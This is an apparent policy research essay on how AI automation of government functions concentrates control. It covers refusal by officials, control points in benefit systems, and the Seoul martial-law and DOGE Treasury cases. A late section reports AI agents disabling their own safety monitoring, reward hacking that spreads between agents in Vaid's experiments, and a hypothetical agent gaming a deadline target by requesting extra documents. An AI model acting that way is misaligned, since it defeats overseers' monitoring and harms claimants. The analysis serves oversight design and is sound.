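Neither percentage shows how many people it takes to change the results. The 700,000 automated decisions might all come from one tax system that two people can alter, or from 70 agencies that each make 10,000 decisions with separate software that three people must agree to change. Changing all of the decisions would take two people in the first government and 210 in the second, but both would report that 70% of their decisions are automated.

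A measure of concentrated control would therefore need to count the fewest people required to change each rule, whether they follow the formal process or use administrator access to edit the live system directly. Otherwise, an agency that formally requires five signatures would report five, even if one engineer with the right password could make the change alone.

It would also need the number of government functions that depend on the same model or platform. If one model supplied all 250,000 recommendations in the example, a single change to it could affect every office that uses them. With 20 separate models, someone would have to make the change 20 times, and others would have more chances to notice.

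Existing figures only hint at how many decisions a change to one automated process could affect and how many employees could make that change. In Sweden, three agencies made 80% of the automated decisions using 46 processes, an average of about 2.1 million decisions per process, so changing one could affect many people. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, doesn't report how many employees could make such a change. It did tell the tax agency to clarify who is responsible for its automated decisions, which suggests that even the agency might have trouble finding out.

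In the American inventory, 102 use cases run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to GovExec. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed use cases for which agencies gave that information. A shared product isn't necessarily a single point of control, since each agency may write its own instructions and set its own permissions, and many of the Copilot uses probably just help staff write. Agencies already have to name their vendors, and OMB could also ask them which model each system uses, how many decisions it makes and how many people can change it. Publishing that last number, unlike publishing those people's names, probably wouldn't help attackers.

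## How human officials limit those who give them orders

If a minister needs forty caseworkers to cut off a city's housing benefit, some of them may refuse, stall until a court steps in, or call a journalist. Several writers on AI consider this dependence on other people one of the main limits on rulers, and expect AI to weaken it.

### The argument from necessary cooperation

Two papers from early 2025 make the argument at length. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, ask how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask how people in general could lose influence over states and economies without anyone seizing anything. The reasoning they share has four steps:

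1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, leak or resign, so some orders fail and rulers never give others.
3. AI systems can do the same work, and developers can build them to obey.
4. Rulers who replace people with such systems need less cooperation, so the limit weakens.

Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working economy. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) wrote that staff obey partly because they accept the ruler's authority, but also for pay and social honour, which they fear losing. A ruler doesn't have to offer an AI agent pay or honour. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have also needed ordinary people as taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave even autocrats a reason to invest in schools. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more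 easily ignore them.

A coup can have very few active participants. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Groups that small can succeed only if the rest of the army stays out of it. Coup leaders therefore also need the cooperation of people who merely have to stand aside, and these usually far outnumber the active participants.

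The third step is the most disputable. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI to obey leaders unconditionally by default, and they think there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. But leaders want obedient systems and already have legitimate authority to ask for them. It's also hard to specify in advance what a system should do if a president and a court disagree about what is legal. And in a war or an emergency, governments may deploy AI with little scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, a popular president demands AI throughout the executive branch that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead. The resignations might help the president by opening up more posts to automate.

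Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Much less capable systems can do many civilian jobs. The third step came true long ago for payments such as Norway's housing allowance, but it hasn't for riot police.

Replacing officials with AI weakens this limit but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to configure and maintain the software, and that person can also refuse. The limit can weaken without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments automate to save money or keep up with rival states, and lose the check as a side effect.

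### Resistance, leaks, speed and attribution

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to American presidents. They expect that, unless policy prevents it, AI will reduce resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders, make scandals less likely to be exposed, let the executive act too fast for the courts to keep up, and make it harder to tell who was responsible.

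Federal employees have their own morals and careers, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to think AI would have any of these incentives. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that discipline works on officials because people value their rank, time and liberty. The threat of prison doesn't work on software. A president can't frighten it into obeying either, so much depends on whether its developers built it to refuse illegal orders.

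O'Keefe and colleagues list cases that became public because employees or officers spoke up: the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the 2013 Snowden disclosures. Governments will want AI that keeps secrets, and may then give it their most controversial work. An inspector could still expose a scandal using an AI agent's log, but only if the inspector can read the log and the people who run the agent can't delete it.

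Third, the slowness of human offices, which has many bad causes, gives courts and parliaments time to act. If software stops payments to a whole city overnight, a judge who issues an order the next week can't undo the missed rent. The claimants have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder than stopping the cut beforehand, especially against the federal government.

The attribution problem arises because an agent working online doesn't have to reveal that it belongs to a government. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a rival politician. Human hackers hide their employers too, so this seems the least novel of the four effects. Still, prosecutors can offer a human hacker a deal for testimony.

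### The chance that somebody refuses

Suppose an order needs 20 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If two system administrators can do the same job, and each is as likely to refuse as an official was, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, because fewer people have to agree.

A determined leader would try to improve the odds of being obeyed. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973 as a case of officials refusing an order. President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry did Nixon lasting damage. A dispute in 2025 over access to the US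 Treasury's payment systems also led to a senior official's departure.

Leaders can also choose their officials in advance. In Brazil, according to the government-learning platform Apolitical, members of the military were due to hold about 6,000 political positions in 2022, or 30% of the total. A leader can also frighten all officials at once, so their decisions to refuse are no longer independent of one another. The table gives the chance that a refusal blocks the order under hypothetical versions of each tactic.

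| Assumption | 20 officials | 2 administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each person independently refuses 5% of the time | 64% | 10% |
| Loyalty screening cuts the rate to 1% | 18% | 2% |
| One replacement stands ready for each refuser, with the same 5% rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Four times out of five everyone is too frightened to refuse; otherwise each refuses 25% of the time | 20% | 9% |

In the last row, each official still refuses 5% of the time on average, but 20 officials are only about twice as good a check as two. Adding officials helps much less if they all lose their nerve at the same time.

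The figures in the table also depend on one refusal being enough to block an order. This is true of a payment that needs both a caseworker's decision and a superior's signature. But if 20 caseworkers each handle a twentieth of the claims, one refusal protects only 5% of claimants, or none if a manager reassigns the files. Without reassignment, the 20 caseworkers together would protect an average of 5% of claimants. Two administrators who must both approve a change would protect more people on average, because the whole order would fail about 10% of the time. If either administrator can make the change alone, the chance that both refuse is one in 400. The design of the approval process can therefore matter more than the number of people employed.

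Some orders fail only if many people refuse. If stopping an order takes ten refusals out of 20 officials, and each official decides independently, the chance of stopping it is roughly one in 90 million. In the example with shared fear, the chance is about one in 360, because on the rare days when officials dare to refuse, many of them do so together. A leak needs only one person with the right document, however the office divides its work. Losing potential leakers may therefore matter more than losing potential refusers.

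### Whether officials do refuse

The traditional ideal of a good official is fairly close to an obedient machine. Weber wrote that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed" with the official's own conviction. The official may object first but must obey if the superior insists. Without this discipline, Weber argued, "the whole apparatus would fall to pieces". He was describing orders that an official thinks wrong, so his account leaves open what an official should do about illegal ones.

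Danish law requires civil servants to refuse clearly illegal orders. In the United States, according to Brookings, the Follow the Rules Act of 2017 bars the government from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing federal employees who refuse to break the law.

Bischoff (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, examined how 1,883 Danish civil servants said they would respond to a minister's request in two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the minister wants to change some rules quickly by administrative order, although the official's office thinks this requires a new law. In the other, a minister facing bad press wants an applicant to get a favourable decision that the law doesn't allow. Two professors of administrative law judged both requests clearly illegal. About 23% of the civil servants said they would help with the first and 8% with the second, either without reservations or after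 voicing concerns.

That leaves large majorities siding with the law, but the survey probably overstates their resistance. Bischoff counted people as resisting if they would help "only after a direct order" and with a clear warning, and the two professors thought it debatable whether that counted as refusal. Survey respondents also tend to give the respectable answer. Denmark's merit-based civil service and low corruption should also make it easier to refuse there than in most countries.

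In Bischoff's study, the odds of complying were 2.7 times as high among respondents who mentioned the career damage from refusing, and 1.8 times as high among those who said that responsibility lies with superiors. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because both figures rely on optional comments, and only 37 people mentioned careers. Civil servants without a law degree had more than twice the odds of complying that lawyers did. Several people described a routine of writing down their objections, following the order and keeping the note in case of trouble. This leaves evidence for a later inquiry, though it doesn't stop the order. An AI agent might not produce such a record unless someone had required it to.

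Studies elsewhere also find considerable willingness to resist. Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, used survey experiments to test how 942 bureaucrats would respond to illiberal policies. Willingness to resist was highest in Brazil, lower in Britain and lowest in the United States. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) surveyed 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys under a far-right president. They used list experiments, which ask people how many actions on a list they would take but not which ones, so that no one has to admit to a particular action. Many were willing to shirk an antidemocratic order, and fewer were willing to sabotage it. Shirking is less risky for an employee because it looks much like ordinary slowness.

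Officials' willingness to resist also depends on their colleagues. In a Brazilian experiment by Mariana Costa Silveira and five co-authors, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, officials were more willing to resist openly when they had support from peers, professional associations and trustworthy complaints offices. They were less likely to resist in secret when colleagues disagreed with them. Real refusals therefore spread or fail together, as in the last row of the table. Automating an agency's first few posts could weaken resistance disproportionately if the people who leave are the ones others relied on for support.

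### Martial law in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops and police to parliament, which had the power to demand that he lift it. According to Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025), a bilingual text of the later judgment, Yoon told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside because there didn't yet seem to be enough members for a vote. He had issued the proclamation without the countersignatures the law required from the prime minister and the relevant ministers.

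The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, complied. Yoon had summoned Cho to a safe house a few hours earlier to discuss the plan, and called Cho six times during the night. Cho and the Seoul police chief posted about 300 officers at the entrances, let lawmakers in briefly and then sealed the grounds for more than two hours, according to Newsday (2025). Cho later claimed to have been keeping order and preventing accidents. The Constitutional Court rejected that claim in December 2025 and removed Cho from office for carrying out orders that Cho clearly knew were unlawful.

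Lower-ranking soldiers and police were less diligent. Some lawmakers climbed the fences to get into parliament, which voted to end martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to the legal-affairs site Just Security. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. It removed Yoon in April 2025, with none of the eight justices dissenting (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). A criminal court convicted Yoon in February 2026.

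The soldiers' and officers' conduct was closer to foot-dragging than to refusal, and the court didn't separate its effect from that of the citizens who barricaded the doors. But it mattered because parliament had to vote before it could be stopped. If the cordon had been machines that did exactly what Cho ordered, Cho's cooperation might have been enough to prevent a vote in time. The crowd outside would have been the main remaining obstacle to blocking the vote.

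### When officials obstruct lawful orders

Officials can use the same freedom against the public. The Dutch grant officers who gave women less than men were using their discretion, and an official who can delay a permit can use the delay to extract a bribe. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI could have less low-level corruption and better services. Human officials also don't reliably protect people from political pressure. Bischoff cites a report that an appeals board had reversed 71% of the Danish immigration service's decisions to deny residence to Syrian refugees, and thinks pressure for fewer permits probably played a part. Software that applied the law as written might have treated those refugees better.

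Officials can also thwart voters by stalling an elected government's lawful reforms because they dislike them. Such a government has a legitimate interest in controlling what its agencies do. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that an obedient AI workforce could make government more responsive to democratic choices. They disagree among themselves about how large a role AI should have.

Officials can't always easily tell which kind of order they are facing. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examines the Israeli government's attempt to curb the Supreme Court and replace legal advisers with political appointees. It argues that civil servants in a polarized society are as divided as other citizens about whether such a plan threatens democracy. Bauer (2023), in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*, sees a dilemma for officials trained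 to implement their elected superiors' choices neutrally.

When an order needs many officials to carry it out, lawful orders are also more likely to be obstructed. Suppose a government gives 99 lawful orders for every unlawful one, each order needs 20 officials, and each official obstructs a lawful order 1% of the time and an unlawful one 5% of the time. Out of 100 orders, about 18 lawful ones would meet some obstruction, and the unlawful one would have a 64% chance of meeting it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the orders are. Delaying 18 permits is easily justified if it stops an attempt to close parliament, but hard to justify if it only stops a minor favour to a minister's friend.

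*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* proposes standard treatment for some decisions and human control for those where fairness or rights are at stake. That seems sensible, but an agency making the choice will notice the delays from human control more readily than the protection it gives against improper orders. The agency can measure delays every month, but years may pass before anyone gives an order that officials ought to refuse.

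## Who can change what an automated government function does

The discretion that IT systems take over from officials tends to end up with a "relatively small number of system designers and data analysts", as Schmitz and Bryson put it. The number depends on the service's design, because most services have several control points and different people may hold each one.

A national housing-benefit service run by AI agents might work like this. System designers turn the statute into rule files and written instructions. A language model from an outside company reads each application, looks the applicant up in government registers, decides the claim and sends a payment request to the treasury. Other software logs what the agents do. Engineers send out updates, and a senior manager can switch the service off. The table describes a typical arrangement, though in a small agency one team might hold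 several of these control points.

| Control point | Usual holder | What a change could do | Who would notice | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Alter who qualifies | Anyone who follows the news | Months |
| Rule files and instructions | Government lawyers and system designers | Alter how agents apply the law | Staff who can read the files | From the next claim |
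| Model | The company that trained it | Alter the agents' judgement | Perhaps nobody, without testing | When the service switches version |
| Registers | Other agencies, such as the tax office | Alter the facts about chosen people | Those people, if they check their data | From the next lookup, in every service that uses the register |
| Credentials and permissions | Security administrators | Let people or agents in, or shut them out | Other administrators, auditors | Minutes |
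| Payment system | Treasury | Hold, stop or redirect money | Claimants who aren't paid | From the next payment run |
| Logs and monitoring | Operations team | Hide any other change | Perhaps nobody, if there is one copy | At once |
| Update channel | Engineers | Send a change to every agent | Other engineers | Minutes or hours |
| Off switch | Senior manager | Stop all decisions | Every claimant | At once |

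### From the statute to the instructions

Parliament debates new statutes in public, so a minister who expects to lose the vote might prefer to change how software applies the existing one. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how this can happen at the US Social Security Administration, where disability examiners must use a program called eCAT that takes them through each claim screen by screen. The agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer base a decision on one rule, but did not change the regulation. The program also generates the explanation that judges later review. Talbert argues that if the software rules out a line of reasoning, the explanation won't contain it, and a judge has no reason to ask why it is missing.

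The agency wanted to stop examiners from using the rule by mistake, and the change may well have been an improvement. But the agency could remove a rule that helps claimants in the same way, and the people who lost money would probably never find out.

AI agents take instructions in ordinary language, and a harmless-looking sentence can change what they do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Four of 68 agents cheated. Another version of the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, a sentence that a colleague checking it before release would probably have approved. With that version, 30 of 68 agents cheated.

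*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that a caseworker can make an exception for one family, but a rule in software can be softened only by redesigning the system. AI agents are less rigid, but whoever writes their instructions decides how lenient all of them may be.

Language models might also take over part of the translation from law to code. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* documents four experiments that tested how well commercial models could translate policy into summaries or code. The experiments used the eligibility rules for US food assistance and for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. If agencies adopt this method, fewer people may have to agree on what an ambiguous term means.

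### The model and the registers

The company that trained the model could change the judgement of every agent in the service, perhaps by accident in a routine upgrade. But retraining would be a clumsy way to delay one region's claims, because it takes specialists and the result is hard to predict. Adding one line to the agents' instructions would probably be enough.

Someone who can change the data an automated function uses can change what it does without touching the agents. Zouridis and colleagues traced how Dutch agencies pass data to one another. A municipality registers a birth, and the population register sends the details to the Social Insurance Bank, which decides most child-benefit claims by computer (77% in 2014). The bank then notifies the body that pays a means-tested supplement, and that body's computers start preparing another application. The tax office's figure for a person's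 income also goes into a national database, which other agencies use for their own means tests. According to Mears's *You reap what you code* (2024), Britain's universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, also takes employees' earnings straight from the tax authority.

In most situations, Dutch agencies don't check the substance of what they receive from other agencies. One false entry could therefore cut several payments to the same person while the benefit service's own rules and logs looked normal. The entry could also be hard to undo. When officials withdrew some decisions stored as codes in the Dutch systems, they couldn't delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong. Another agency's software may still read the code without the note.

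### Credentials and payments

A credential is a password or digital key that lets a person or program into a system, and permissions determine what its holder can do there. A security administrator could cut the agents off from one region's files, or give a minister's adviser permission to edit the agents' instructions. The system would then treat the adviser's edits as valid. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

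US federal payments are an example of divided control. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal bodies in fiscal year 2025, over 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury inspector general's audit *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). In the Bureau's Secure Payment System, one person at the paying agency enters a batch of payments and a certifying officer approves it. The Bureau doesn't let the same person do both, and each appointment lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. Certifying officers are personally responsible for proper payment, according to a Bureau information sheet.

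The head of an agency is the only appointing official who may appoint themselves as certifying officer, but someone else must still enter the payments. Involving two people doesn't guarantee that either examines the payment properly. The auditors found that the bureau had issued duplicate international payments, and the bureau's managers replied that the paying agency had failed to verify them before certifying.

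Before sending a payment, the Treasury also checks the payee against a database of people who owe debts to federal or state agencies, and withholds funds if it finds a match. Someone able to add false debts to that database could reduce people's benefits without involving the agency that granted them.

### Logs, updates and the off switch

A log is a useful check only if the people who might want to hide something can't edit it. If the engineers who change the agents' instructions also run the logging software, one of them could make a change on Monday, reverse it on Friday and delete both entries.

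Engineers often send an update to one region first and watch for errors before releasing it everywhere. This is good practice, but it also gives the service a way to treat one region differently, and a deliberate delay in updating a region could look like part of a pilot.

The off switch stops every payment at once, which would cause an outcry within days. A minister who wanted to punish a particular region would find a separate switch for each region far more useful. The manager who holds the off switch could also use it to block an improper change, but may hesitate if the agency no longer employs enough caseworkers to keep payments going without the AI agents.

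### Delaying one region's claims

Suppose a minister wants to delay housing-benefit claims from the north but has no legal authority to do so. Fifty of the agency's 500 caseworkers handle the north's 3,000 monthly claims, under five team leaders and a head of office. To delay every claim, the minister needs all 56 people to cooperate.

The head of office could more easily move 45 of the 50 caseworkers to other work, with the team leaders' help. Those 45 would have to accept a transfer, but not do anything that looked improper. The remaining five would decide 300 claims a month, so the backlog would grow by 2,700 a month and reach 8,100 after three months. Six people would have organized this without anyone having to sign an unlawful decision.

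This would be hard to keep secret, though. The caseworkers would see the northern files pile up, and some would guess why. If each of the 56 people understands what is going on and has an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance of a leak is about 43%. If all 500 caseworkers work it out, the chance is above 99%.

Now suppose agents decide the claims under one shared configuration that a single administrator can edit. The minister needs only that administrator, and at the same 1% rate, the chance that the administrator talks is 1%. The administrator adds a sentence telling the agents to ask northern applicants for further proof of residence before deciding, and every new northern claim slows down from the next morning. Each claimant gets a polite letter asking for a document, which looks like ordinary diligence. Someone would have to compare waiting times between regions to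 see the pattern.

Separate approvals make this harder. If one office has to approve changes to the rules and another has to release them, the minister needs two people to cooperate. Adding a third approval at the payment stage doesn't by itself raise the number to three, because a certifying officer examines the payments that arrive, and a delayed claim produces none. The payment office would also have to compare each run with the list of pending claims, notice that the north's share had fallen from a tenth to almost nothing, and have the power to stop the delay. Payment approval therefore protects better against improper spending than against improper withholding.

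The table counts the fewest people the minister needs in each case.

| Arrangement | People who must go along |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers sit on the files | 56 |
| Managers transfer caseworkers away | 6, plus 45 who accept an ordinary transfer |
| Agents, with one administrator able to edit the configuration | 1 |
| Agents, with separate approval for rules and for release | 2 |
| The same, if the payment office can also detect and stop a delay | 3 |
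| Two signatures at each of those three stages | 6 |
| Any of the agent services, if one administrator has unrestricted emergency access | 1 |

Anyone with emergency access can bypass all the approvals. Requiring six signatures is also a weaker check if the minister appoints all the signatories, or if one administrator can grant all the permissions. Six signatories would still be much less likely to leak than an office of 500.

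### Legal authority and practical ability

The right to change a system and the ability to change it often belong to different people. Zouridis and colleagues stress that ministers and top managers still have the legal power to decide whether to adopt what engineers propose. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers suggests software changes to managers. The developers have no formal decision-making power, but they steer much of the software's development, presumably because managers mostly choose among their suggestions.

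People can also have the ability to change a system without the right to do so. Treasury OIG found that the bureau had mistakenly given a Treasury employee write access to the Secure Payment System's database instead of read-only access. The bureau corrected the error the next day, and the employee hadn't used the access. In a separate letter from February, Treasury OIG (2026) reported that the bureau hadn't properly ensured that users who left their jobs lost access to the same system within two business days, so a former employee's password may have kept working after their authority ended.

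A minister can lawfully order a change to old software and still wait a long time to get it. In the Dutch child-benefit and tax systems, for example, programmers had added to the code for so many years that even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest.

A minister acting unlawfully can at first change an automated function in any way they are practically able to. Legal authority matters afterwards, because it determines whether an official can justify refusing to comply and whether a court can reverse the change.

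### When automation leaves control dispersed

Tangled old code gives people some accidental protection. If the north's claims ran on a 30-year-old system that only four programmers understood, the minister would need at least one of them to change it, and the work might take months. Incompatible systems also keep a change from spreading, because someone has to rewrite it for each one. But old code and incompatible systems obstruct lawful reforms and court orders just as much.

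Separate agencies and local governments are a stronger obstacle to one person changing a function across the whole country. Florida and Texas, for example, have their own software for deciding who qualifies for benefits, so a federal official who wanted to slow claims in both would need help from people in both states. If the north in the example had its own government and its own system, the minister would have to get northern officials to delay payments to their own voters. But a northern governor might be able to delay those payments as easily as the minister did through the national system, so this separation protects people much less from their own local leaders.

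The division of control among separate agencies may not last. Bovens and Zouridis argued that there is much less pressure to automate where officials work in many independent agencies, but that automation creates pressure to centralize. AI agents could add to that pressure because they can work across systems that were never designed to connect. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the long-term vision for Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot, as an interface that coordinates the agents of different agencies. Every agency could then keep its old software and still depend on one shared set of instructions. Agencies that rely on the same income register or the same supplier's model are also less separate than they look.

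Publishing the rule files lets far more people find out about a change, though it doesn't increase the number of people the minister needs to make one. If the service published its instructions and every change to them, a claimants' group in the north could read the sentence about proof of residence the day it appeared. Universal credit's source code isn't public, which Child Poverty Action Group's *You Reap What You Code* (2023) treats as a breach of the rule of law because outsiders struggle to scrutinize the system. Publication helps only if the published files are the ones running, so outsiders also need a way to test that, such as rerunning a sample of decisions. Agencies have a fair reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but someone could hide an improper rule among them.

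Tamper-evident logs make it harder to cover up a change. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone edits Monday's entry, the code stored in Tuesday's entry no longer matches it. An administrator could recalculate every later code to hide the edit, so the agency has to keep sending the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or a court. Even then, the log can't reveal a change that the software never recorded.

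### When agents depart from their instructions

The agents described so far do whatever they are configured to do. But in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

AI agents in a benefits service could delay claims from the north without anyone intending it. Suppose the agency wants claims decided within five days but doesn't count the time an applicant spends looking for a missing document. An agent that asks for another document whenever it falls behind will meet the target, and northern applicants may get most of these requests if their records are less complete. Because nobody ordered the delay, officials have no order to refuse, and a minister who liked the result could let it continue without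 anyone's help.

One agent doing this would affect only its own cases, but Vaid's experiments are evidence that such behaviour can spread. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then did so too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

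Failures that spread are much harder to guard against than independent ones. If two agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent instead copied the first one's cheat 94% of the time after seeing it accepted, both would cheat at least 6.6% of the time. An agency might give each region its own agent so that one bad agent can't harm the whole country. If the agents read one another's files, this may give much less protection than the agency expects.

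Catching cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the shared record still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents did more. In the large networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% with these warnings and 30% without them.

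These rates probably don't carry over directly to a benefits office. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. A government could reduce the risk by running every service on whichever model behaves best in such experiments, but that model's supplier would then have some control over all of them.

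## Cases in which a few people redirected a state function through its software

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to hold up foreign aid through the Treasury's payment systems, entered living immigrants in the government's death records, and used an AI tool to choose which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. A few people started each effort. Each involved either the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, or people Musk had installed.

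All three cases are evidence about whether a few people can redirect a state function by controlling its software. But two involved ordinary software, and in the third a language model only made recommendations, so they don't show what AI agents would do if someone ordered them to redirect a state function.

### A request to stop payments at the Treasury

On 24 January 2025, four days after the inauguration, Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming Treasury secretary, asked the department to pause payments from the foreign aid agency USAID that were already waiting for processing, according to Polantz and Mattingly's *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*. The request went beyond the department's usual role of sending payments that other agencies have certified. Katz also wanted Tom Krause, who led DOGE's team at the Treasury, to have access to the payment systems.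 The president had ordered a freeze on foreign development aid, and Katz's email singled out a programme that funded health care in poorer countries.

David Lebryk, a career official of more than 35 years who was briefly acting secretary, refused the request. He replied that he didn't think the Treasury could legally stop a payment that an agency had certified, and suggested that the State Department, which oversees USAID, withdraw the payments. Krause answered that Lebryk might be legally liable for not complying. Lebryk told Inskeep (2025), in *Partnership for Public Service names David Lebryk as federal employee*, that the requests had seemed both unwise and illegal. Nobody fired him, but he understood that he had to leave, and he did so the following week. The Treasury called his account a "mischaracterization" without giving details.

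Around 26 January, the department's leaders approved a narrower plan. *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025), by the career official who oversees federal disbursements, describes how it worked. Treasury staff would look for payments that the freeze might cover and pass them to the State Department, which would decide whether to hold them. A day later, the State Department chose to intercept USAID's files before they reached the Treasury, which was close to what Lebryk had suggested. The Treasury process went ahead on 31 January for four other accounts, three of them connected with refugee programmes. Career staff first searched for the files by hand, and then Marko Elez, a software engineer and the only other member of Krause's team, helped to automate the search.

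This needed more cooperation than Katz's original request. Treasury leaders had to approve the process, staff had to run it, someone at the State Department had to ask for a hold, and the paying agency still had to certify each payment. The process also caught little. On 7 February staff flagged four files, the State Department concluded that it had no authority over them, and the Treasury paid them the same day.

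On 10 February the Treasury held one payment from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, another aid agency. Robinson swore that the corporation's own certifying official had asked for this, but the court later wrote that the State Department had asked. Agencies usually can withdraw their own payments, so the new process stopped money that the paying agency wanted to send only if the court's version is right. By then a court order in a separate case had also removed some payments from the review.

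The aid stopped anyway. Polantz and Mattingly reported that the president's order had paused spending on the health programme for 90 days. Lebryk had delayed an attempt to let political appointees block another agency's spending at the Treasury, but the delay didn't help the patients who depended on the programme. On 13 February, Krause took over the duties of fiscal assistant secretary, the post Lebryk had just retired from.

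### Who got into the payment systems

Lebryk had also opposed giving DOGE access to the systems. After he lost that argument, the remaining career staff tried to limit what the newcomers could do. Joseph Gioeli, a career official responsible for the systems' security, listed the precautions in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025). Elez had to use a laptop that logged his activity. He could read the payment databases but was not supposed to be able to change them. He worked on copies of the source code in a separate environment from which he couldn't alter the live system.

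Some of these precautions failed. Elez, a Treasury employee, mistakenly received write access to the Secure Payment System but didn't use it. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) traces the mistake to an access request that was amended several times and ended with the entry "read/write". Gioeli dated the error to 5 February and GAO to 31 January, so the record of when Elez could alter federal payments is in doubt.

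GAO also found that the payment bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls it examined. Elez had emailed an unencrypted file with the names and payment amounts of more than 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency, and the bureau discovered this only by examining his laptop after he resigned. A log of who typed a command can also miss the person who asked for it. Krause never had his own account. He watched over the shoulders of staff who opened the systems for him, which left no log in his name, and the bureau couldn't give GAO a full list of what he had seen.

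Nineteen states sued on 7 February, and a judge restricted access the next day. Two weeks later, *Opinion and Order* by Vargas (2025), the judge then in charge of the case, barred DOGE's team from Treasury systems that held personal or confidential financial data. But Vargas refused to stop officials from developing automated or manual ways to halt payments. Vargas held that the remedy should address only the injury before the court, which was the possible disclosure of the states' bank details.

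In March another judge, in Washington, refused a request from a group of unions to block DOGE's access, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Can Keep Access to Treasury Payment Systems, Court Says* (2025). In April Vargas gave one more DOGE employee access, and in May allowed in others who completed training and vetting, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*.

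The government's personnel director announced in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed, according to Sanders (2026). The court dismissed the states' suit on 23 September 2026. According to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*, it did so because the end of DOGE had made the complaint about access moot and because the states hadn't alleged that anyone ultimately cancelled money due to them. The dismissal seems to leave open the question Lebryk raised at the start, whether the Treasury may stop a payment that another agency has certified.

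### Living immigrants in the death records

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration added 6,231 living immigrants to its database of people who have died, known as the Death Master File. The immigrants had obtained their Social Security numbers legally, under programmes that gave them temporary permission to live and work in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the aim was to cut them off from bank accounts, credit cards and government benefits. According to AP's *What we know about the Social Security Administration* (2025), the White House said that removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage people to "self-deport".

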